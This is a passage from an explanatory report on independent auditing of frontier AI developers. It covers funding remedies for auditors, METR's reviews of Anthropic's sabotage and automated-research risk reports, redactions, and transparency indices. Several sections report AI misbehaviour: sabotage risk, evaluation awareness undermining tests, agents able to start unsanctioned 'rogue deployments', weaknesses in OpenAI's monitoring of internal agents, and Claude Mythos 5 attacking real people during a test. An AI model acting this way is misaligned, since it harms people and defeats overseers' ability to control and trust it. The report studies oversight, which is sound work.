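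The United States changed its rules for financial auditors after accounting scandals at companies such as the energy firm Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of public companies under a private non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who can perform audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

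Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues, writing in 2013, knew of no reform in any field that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. The American approach leaves the conflict of interest in place and adds closer oversight of auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* credits the combination of oversight, licensing and shared accounting standards with creating the trust that investors now take for granted. Fathom is an advocacy group that also helps fund AVERI. An oversight body for AI would lack shared standards, so it would have to write the rules while judging whether auditors had followed them.

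### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Makes leniency riskier for auditors | The developer still chooses and pays |
| Assignment by a regulator | Choice of auditor | Other business; a shortage of qualified auditors |
| Pooled funding | Fees | Choice of auditor, unless whoever runs the pool also selects |
| Unpaid non-profit reviewers | Fees | Access; reliance on donors |
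| Government testers | Fees and choice | Access, unless the law guarantees it; political pressure |
| Legal protection for researchers | Permission to test | No view of internal records or unreleased models |

Licensing works only if someone checks the auditors' work. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example has five similar clients, so losing its licence would cost it up to $50 million in fees over five years. With a 5% chance of being caught, it would expect to lose $2.5 million by filing a false report, less than the $4 million it would lose by filing an honest one. With a 10% chance, the expected loss would rise to $5 million, making the honest report less costly. In the EU, the think tank interface has proposed that the AI Office accredit and oversee evaluators, with grants and other public funding to increase their number. Those grants would also make evaluators less reliant on fees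 from developers.

According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. A pool would be affordable. If 12 companies each needed a $2 million audit, and second teams rechecked a fifth of the work at the same rate, the pool would cost about $29 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its plans with Accenture. Contributions should be compulsory, because a company that can stop paying after a bad report still has power over the auditor.

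Non-profits can refuse fees from developers, but they still need money. AVERI lists its donors, none of whom provides most of its funding. They include several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered it free use of their models. Such disclosures let readers judge the conflict of interest. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Shared beliefs can influence which risks a reviewer looks for, even when there is no financial conflict. Using reviewers with different views and publishing their disagreements would therefore help.

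Government testers do not depend on developers for business, but they answer to politicians. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is supposed to be independent. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An administration could press testers to be lenient with a company it favours or to find fault with one it dislikes. A fixed term for the agency's head and a duty to publish results would reduce that risk, though some national security findings would have to stay secret.

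Researchers who test public models without permission are the least dependent on developers, but they may be breaking a company's terms of use. They could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit, even if they only wanted to report a flaw. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", rules that protect good-faith research and auditing from these consequences. To qualify, a researcher might have to avoid other people's data, tell the company about the problem and give it time to fix it before publishing.

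The protection would apply only to people who followed established good practice, and Brundage and colleagues warn against leaving a gap in liability. This limit is sensible because good intentions do not make a test harmless, as Mythos 5's attempted attack on real people showed, and anyone injured by a careless test should still be able to sue. Safe harbours would also allow a wider range of people to look for faults.

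For compliance audits, the most promising combination is a licensed auditor assigned by a regulator, a compulsory levy to pay for the work and random back-checks of the auditor's work. Even with these safeguards, the audit has to address questions that matter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that poorly designed outside assessment systems could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

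### Anthropic's terms for its evaluators

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. Companies could redact a report only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators could speak directly to the board, would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and could count on keeping their funding after an unflattering report. Some signatories work for METR, SecureBio and other organisations that do this work, so they have an interest in favourable terms, but most of the conditions would also help readers.

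Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its six embedded evaluators from METR can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. The team also uses the company's equipment and offices, which makes sense for security but leaves the evaluators dependent on Anthropic for their daily work.

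Anthropic gives new auditors less control over what they publish. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside reviewers should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them. According to Stan, Anthropic later told Reuters that organisations it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and sign off reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. A new firm may well misunderstand a complicated system, so it would be reasonable to give Anthropic a chance to correct factual errors. But a right of sign-off also lets the company hold back a correct report, and new firms are likely to have the least power to object. OpenAI says it does not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and reviewers can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

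The arrangement with Accenture fits awkwardly with Anthropic's own principle. The evaluators work for Faculty, and one contract may be a large part of Faculty's income even if it is a small part of Accenture's. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The company has given some outsiders unusually deep access, but it still chooses its evaluators and sets most of their terms. The oversight would be more convincing if evaluators had fixed contracts that Anthropic could not end because of a finding, and if new firms had the same right to publish as METR.

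## Publishing an outside review: what has been done and what was withheld

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports about a year before Anthropic announced that METR staff would work inside the company. METR's published reviews show how much an outside body can tell the public in practice. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was giving METR far more access than at the start but also removing far more from what METR wrote.

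| Published | Subject | Non-public evidence METR saw | What readers did not get | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, sample test data, staff answers | Small parts of Anthropic's report | Risk low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Five passages of Anthropic's report | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
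| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February risk report | A supplement on the staff survey and internal monitoring | The supplement and the internal tests | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| November 2026 | Pace of AI research at Anthropic | Internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing; about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Progress about twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI |
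| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Passages that METR describes in general terms | Risk low, but an early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

### Two reviews of sabotage risk

Anthropic's summer 2025 pilot report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, including hidden flaws in code and interference with government decisions, and concluded that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR's staff checked the report. They read the full text and a critical review by one of Anthropic's teams, then questioned key employees in writing and in calls. They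 also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions their judgement would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly objected that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims through reasoning too simple for Anthropic's tests to detect, though METR thought this unlikely. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not have worked if a developer had tried to game the review.

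Anthropic asked METR to publicly assess its redactions. METR considered what kind of material was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the secrecy harmed the public too much, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements. The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They mostly concerned training methods and differences between models, and METR found them justified. One set mattered to METR's conclusion because it showed how much Anthropic had scaled up the training of Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate with METR, but it did not publish the estimate.

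An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. As a result, readers see a stronger argument than the one Anthropic first made. METR handled this better in 2026 by publishing two reviews each time, one of the report as it had received it and one of the version it expected Anthropic to publish. It advised readers to use the first.

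The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its review on 12 March 2026, about a month after the date of the version of the report it had received. METR (2026) again accepted the conclusion but found the argument less convincing. It worried that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

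Public use provides good evidence about a model, but only after release, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to release the model. There is no such evidence for models that only employees use, so their reviewers will have to rely more on the kinds of test that METR found inadequate.

### The survey of 16 employees

In May 2026 METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, but rejected the argument for it. Most of Anthropic's tests of research ability had become too easy to be useful, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

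METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes two problems with the survey that METR considered significant. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. A claim that the risk is very low depends on knowing which of them is right. METR also doubted that employees could judge the question accurately, especially for a model they had not used for long.

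METR treated the survey's small sample and framing as minor problems. Anthropic told respondents that the survey would help it decide whether the model had reached a particular safety level, and it labelled the table containing the crucial question as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. An employee who wanted to be helpful could easily have given the answer Anthropic seemed to expect.

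The miscount arose after the survey, when Anthropic contacted the five of the 16 employees who had at first given an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic later reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up conversation, and that one did not answer. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

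Even a gentle follow-up can bias a survey if it goes only to people whose answers suggest danger. If two of the other 11 employees had ticked the lowest box because they misread the question, nobody would have found out. Anthropic could have avoided this risk by contacting all 16.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that no survey could have filled. Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully automate research, but AI progress could speed up dramatically well before full automation. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only chose what to study.

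METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had evidence that Anthropic had not used. METR had tested the model itself, and by then the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. With only Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Someone who read only METR's conclusion would have learned that the two organisations agreed, but not that Anthropic had failed to show what it claimed.

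Anthropic sent METR the supplement on 6 March. METR returned a list of disagreements on 25 March and delivered both versions of its review on 27 April. Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and to veto publication, but did neither. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have asked questions if no review had appeared. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that change earlier, such as how quickly its training methods were becoming more efficient.

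### One reviewer at four companies

METR tried a different arrangement in the same spring. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assesses whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, which then approved the private facts that METR could publish. METR then wrote a public report on all four companies, none of which had the right to approve it. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

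METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in 2026.

This arrangement has advantages over reviewing one company's report. METR chose the question and asked it of four competing companies in the same month. It also examined the models the companies were using internally, so it did not have to wait for a release. A regulator that wanted to review the whole industry regularly could reasonably start from this design.

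It would have to change the terms, though, because METR let any company leave the project silently at any point before approving private information for publication. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its confidential report and left, the public report could look the same. Requiring the reviewer to name the participants at the start would solve this, although some companies might then refuse to join.

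METR also disclosed other compromises. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it rarely pushed back against them. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected these decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers therefore learned something about risk across the industry but very little about which of the four companies had the most to fix.

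### How METR discloses redactions

METR set out its approach to transparency on 14 October 2026 and applied it in its November work at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

Under these terms, METR can tell readers that the company removed nothing, that it removed something unimportant, or that it removed something a conclusion depends on. US state laws require a developer to describe its own redactions, which gives it a reason to make them sound trivial. Under METR's terms, the description comes from METR, which has seen the missing text and did not choose to remove it.

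*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms, although METR published it six days after its new approach. This fairly short review covers another part of the August risk report and is based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. METR expected later work to have different terms.

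Readers who know that a finding depends on redacted evidence still don't know whether that evidence was one precise measurement that any expert would accept or many ambiguous figures that took weeks to interpret. At Anthropic it was largely the second. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it, so another competent reviewer might have read it differently.

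### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, spending roughly half a person-year on a single question. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

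*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. METR neither requested nor received access to test those models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's figures.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was much less sure of this.

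Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

Readers can still check part of the finding on speed. METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also showed that this figure was fragile, since other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would have accepted a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the withheld evidence can't have established the speed very precisely.

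The data on unreleased models were still valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Data from the internal models make that argument much harder to defend. System cards published at release could not have shown this, because some of these models were never released.

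Readers have much less evidence about the cause of the faster pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is now responsible for most of it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted text, and so also had to take this finding largely on trust.

One piece of public evidence is an informal poll in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave it very little weight, which is consistent with its criticism of the February survey. The figure also isn't as far from METR's estimate as it looks. Cotra reasons that overall progress depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before for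 the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the required speed-up in labour is the square of the improvement in methods:

2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The calculation is rough, and it starts from METR's estimate, so it can't confirm that estimate. But it shows that a tenfold gain in personal speed and a doubling of overall progress could both be true.

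METR also disclosed some awkward facts about the review process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion by then, so the question remains open. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

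### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the most important claim, that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

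Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

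METR was right about this. A figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and the uncertainty in any of these measurements is much larger than that. The public wording was defensible as a statement of Anthropic's best guess, and the company had reasons to think its estimate was too high. But Anthropic's own policy set two as the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Most readers would have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was some way below that threshold, when Anthropic thought it might already have reached it.

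Anthropic could have said in one sentence that its central estimate was just under two, that this was probably too high, and that the true figure might still be above two. That disclosure seems unlikely to have helped a competitor. Such redactions are harder for readers to notice than missing figures, because the remaining sentence is accurate and looks complete.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give a warning before the danger becomes serious. But the warning reached the public nearly four months late, so it was of little use to them.

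### Competitors' gain and the public's loss

Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, defended them in a post that the Associated Press reported and Brinsa describes. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

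The case for secrecy here is stronger than most companies can make, because publishing the document might increase the risk that METR was trying to measure, which is that AI research will move too fast for people to control. A rival could use an explanation of which parts of research AI has sped up, and what still holds the rest back, to decide where to invest.

The same redactions also protect Anthropic's very valuable commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. In the pilot review, METR publicly said that Anthropic's redactions were justified. In November, it reported the company's reason for redacting without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

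There are good reasons to give that judgement considerable weight. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence before, took no fee, and disclosed facts that an evaluator anxious to look impressive would have left out. But Brinsa also reports that its team was not unanimous about the main conclusion. When insiders who have seen all the evidence disagree, outsiders would normally want to examine it and find out why.

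Cotra had argued in September that nobody can base safety standards on opaque judgement. The November assessment illustrates the problem. If METR had published the measures that convinced it, other developers could have calculated them too, and a regulator could have asked for them. Developers and regulators know that useful measures exist but not what they are.

Anthropic says in its October update that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and wants them to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. In November, the public received the conclusions but only part of the evidence.

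Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and thinks Congress should obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators are not competitors, so Anthropic's stated reason does not apply to them directly, though a leak would do the same damage as publication. A second evaluator could read the unredacted text under the same confidentiality rules and state publicly whether it reached the same conclusion. That would be quicker than a subpoena and would reveal almost nothing to rivals. Anthropic could also publish the missing passages after a year or two, when its training methods will probably have changed.

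A description of a training method could save a rival months of work, so it deserves more protection than an estimate of how much faster research has become. From that estimate and its margin of error, rivals would mostly learn that Anthropic is ahead, which they already suspect. Companies should have to give a much stronger reason for redacting such an estimate.

### Reviews by other bodies

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, has worked with METR inside OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, a three-week exercise found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used, up to 21 July, to monitor its internal AI agents. The exercise independently established that the vulnerabilities existed, but METR has not verified OpenAI's claim that it has fixed those affecting its production systems. The same team could check the fixes on a second visit, which a review agreement could provide for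 from the start.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic published separate accounts of the July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people. AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. Because both published their reasoning, outsiders can compare their competing explanations of why newer models behaved better in replays.

AISI had designed and run the test that went wrong, so it had a reason to emphasise the model's behaviour over its own precautions. Anthropic had the opposite incentive. Separate published accounts from two interested parties can still be more informative than one from an impartial reviewer whose evidence stays secret, provided that both parties had access to the relevant records.

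### Anthropic's threshold statement

Anthropic's acceleration threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly attributable to AI. Cotra explains that the company can either observe or expect the doubling, and that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research.

Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

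The order of events doesn't show that METR's review changed Anthropic's mind. Before METR published anything, Anthropic had already announced that it was close, and METR's findings came from data that Anthropic already had. Anthropic's stated basis also differs from METR's, which was mostly a measurement of progress over the previous year. A draft or a conversation with METR's staff may have influenced the decision, but nothing in the filing indicates this.

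METR's estimate would not have settled the question on its own. It compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI made much difference. METR noted that progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger. It is also unclear how much of the increase must come from AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, assuming the contributions simply add together.

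Anthropic avoided these difficulties by relying on its expectations, which the policy allows. That was the cautious choice, but it gives outsiders even less to check, because a company's expectations about its unreleased models depend on the kind of forecast that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) had predicted that a developer would change or otherwise ignore a threshold if its model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. Anthropic did at least declare that it had met this threshold. The declaration may also affect its next risk report. If Anthropic redacts that report as heavily as it redacted METR's assessment, its policy will probably require a full external review.

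## Checking whether developers meet their disclosure duties

A state official, a hospital buying AI software or a campaign group usually has only what a developer has published, whereas METR's staff could question Anthropic's employees for eleven weeks. These readers can still find many breaches. They can confirm that each document exists and appeared on time, compare it with the developer's duties, identify which claims an outsider could check, and follow up on the gaps.

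### Working through a transparency report

Suppose a large developer releases a new model in California, and a watchdog group wants to check the transparency report that SB 53 requires by release day. The group saves a dated copy of the developer's website that day as evidence in case the report is late. It also saves the safety framework so it can spot any material change and look for the justification the developer must publish.

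The group then writes each duty on its own line: a summary of the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the company took under its framework. It also lists each promise in the framework, since SB 53 makes those promises binding. Beside each line, the group copies the passage that meets the duty, or writes "missing" or "can't tell". Finding the passage can be slow because developers label their sections differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, so a checker who searches for only one phrase may mark published information as missing.

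A complete checklist shows only that the company addressed each subject. The group still has to ask what would expose a false claim.

| Claim in the report | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| An outside body tested the model in April | Ask that body what it tested and with what access |
| The model scored 60% on a public benchmark | Repeat the test on the released model, allowing for its safeguards |
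| Staff ran every test that the framework requires | Very little without internal records, though an auditor could check |
| The catastrophic risk is low | Judge the published argument, since no single measurement settles it |

A report may satisfy California's law and still give a hospital little reason to rely on it if all its important claims are like the last two.

The options for following up depend on who is asking. A large buyer can refuse to sign a contract until the developer answers, which may work faster than legal action. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that in California only the attorney general can sue. A watchdog there can do little more than write to the company, tell the attorney general and publish what it found. In the EU, a company that builds products on someone else's model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose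 AI models* (2026) to complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Several groups have done the first two steps for many companies at once and turned the results into scores. The longest-running effort is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and other universities. They write 100 indicators, each describing something a company could disclose, and gather information about what each company does. They then score the company out of 100 and invite it to clarify its practices.

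| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Company reports, or the researchers' own search for six companies | 40.69 | 95 |

These averages are a poor guide to whether companies became more open and then more secretive. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators, but in 2024 companies could publish new information in the reports they submitted, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. For 2025 the researchers rewrote many indicators, adding questions about how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

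The newcomers explain only part of the fall. Six companies that the researchers had also scored in 2024, including Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, lost an average of 15.5 points, though harder questions could account for much of that. The clearest evidence of a real decline is the individual disclosures that stopped. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

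*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that companies were least transparent about training data, training compute, how their models are used after release and how those models affect the economy. They were much more willing to report test results, but none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't rule out that the models saw test questions during training.

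### Scores for 39 models and nine companies

*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower study that assessed 39 models from 13 providers using 21 questions from the EU Code's transparency chapter and its documentation form. The researchers work at Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and identity-document company, and wanted to help public bodies choose a model. Each answer scored zero if the provider had published no information, one point for partial information, and two for clear and verifiable information.

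Total scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42. Providers documented a model's identity, architecture and access terms well, but averaged 11.5% on computing and energy. They gave no figure for the energy used to train 33 of the 39 models.

Providers that had signed the Code scored only slightly higher than those that had not. Part of that lead is automatic, because signing the Code is one of the 21 questions. Most of the rest came from information about intended use and deployment, and almost none from information about training data or energy. Dalerci and colleagues collected their evidence between March and May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules. The Act also lets providers give much of this documentation to the AI Office or to business customers without publishing it. A public buyer can therefore use a zero in the study to see what information is unavailable, but not as proof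 of a breach.

Scoring of this kind also involves considerable judgement. An automated scorer and the human researchers at first disagreed on 27.4% of the answers. After the researchers reviewed the disputed cases and wrote extra scoring notes, disagreement fell to 16.2%, or three to four answers per model. A buyer therefore has little reason to treat a gap of one or two points as meaningful.

The Future of Life Institute's index grades safety practices more broadly, including disclosure. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts read evidence on nine companies, organised under 37 indicators, and gave grades from A to F. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, so a company can be fairly open about preparations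 that experts consider inadequate.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and the grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much these items affected the result.

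### Disclosed, checkable and true

A developer's score depends heavily on which disclosures are assessed. xAI got 14 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index, a D for information sharing from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, and about 80% from Mamirov and colleagues. Mamirov and colleagues use an automated system that searches for public documents and has three language models vote on whether each subject is detailed, mentioned or absent. It gives 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks and only 5% to hardware, software and energy use, whereas the transparency index devotes about a third of its indicators to the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. A company that describes its safety tests at length but says little about its data will therefore do well under the automated system and badly in the index. The automated system costs less than $3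 for 50 models, but it may reward long documents that are easy to find.

These checklists don't establish whether a disclosure is true. A developer whose model failed a hacking test only because a software tool was broken would still get full marks for describing the tasks and the budget. Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research would also have passed, even though the company wrote in its private report that it was plausible AI had done so.

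A more useful index would separately score whether a company disclosed something, whether an outsider could check it, and whether anyone had checked it. Most companies would have almost no marks for the third score at first, but including it would reward developers for inviting reviewers, which a count of disclosures hardly does.

### Missing audits in New York City

The indices start from a known list of companies, but the public doesn't know which employers have a duty to publish under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify job applicants. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and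 found 18 audits and 13 notices.

Those figures do not give a compliance rate. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly, for example as relying on the tool's score alone or giving it more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets that definition. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be breaking the law. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 9% if 200 did. An employer whose audit revealed a large racial gap would also have a strong reason to decide that the law did not apply.

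Enforcement did little to settle the matter. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

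Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem because they cover a handful of well-known companies whose releases make the news. But the developer still decides whether an update is a "substantial" modification, whether an incident is serious enough to report and whether an internal model creates a new risk. Legislators could help by requiring developers to state when a duty does not apply and why, because a false statement is easier to punish than silence. Under such a rule, a New York employer would have had to write that it used a hiring tool but gave the score little weight. California already requires something similar on one point, since a transparency report must describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement even when there was none.

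### California's first year

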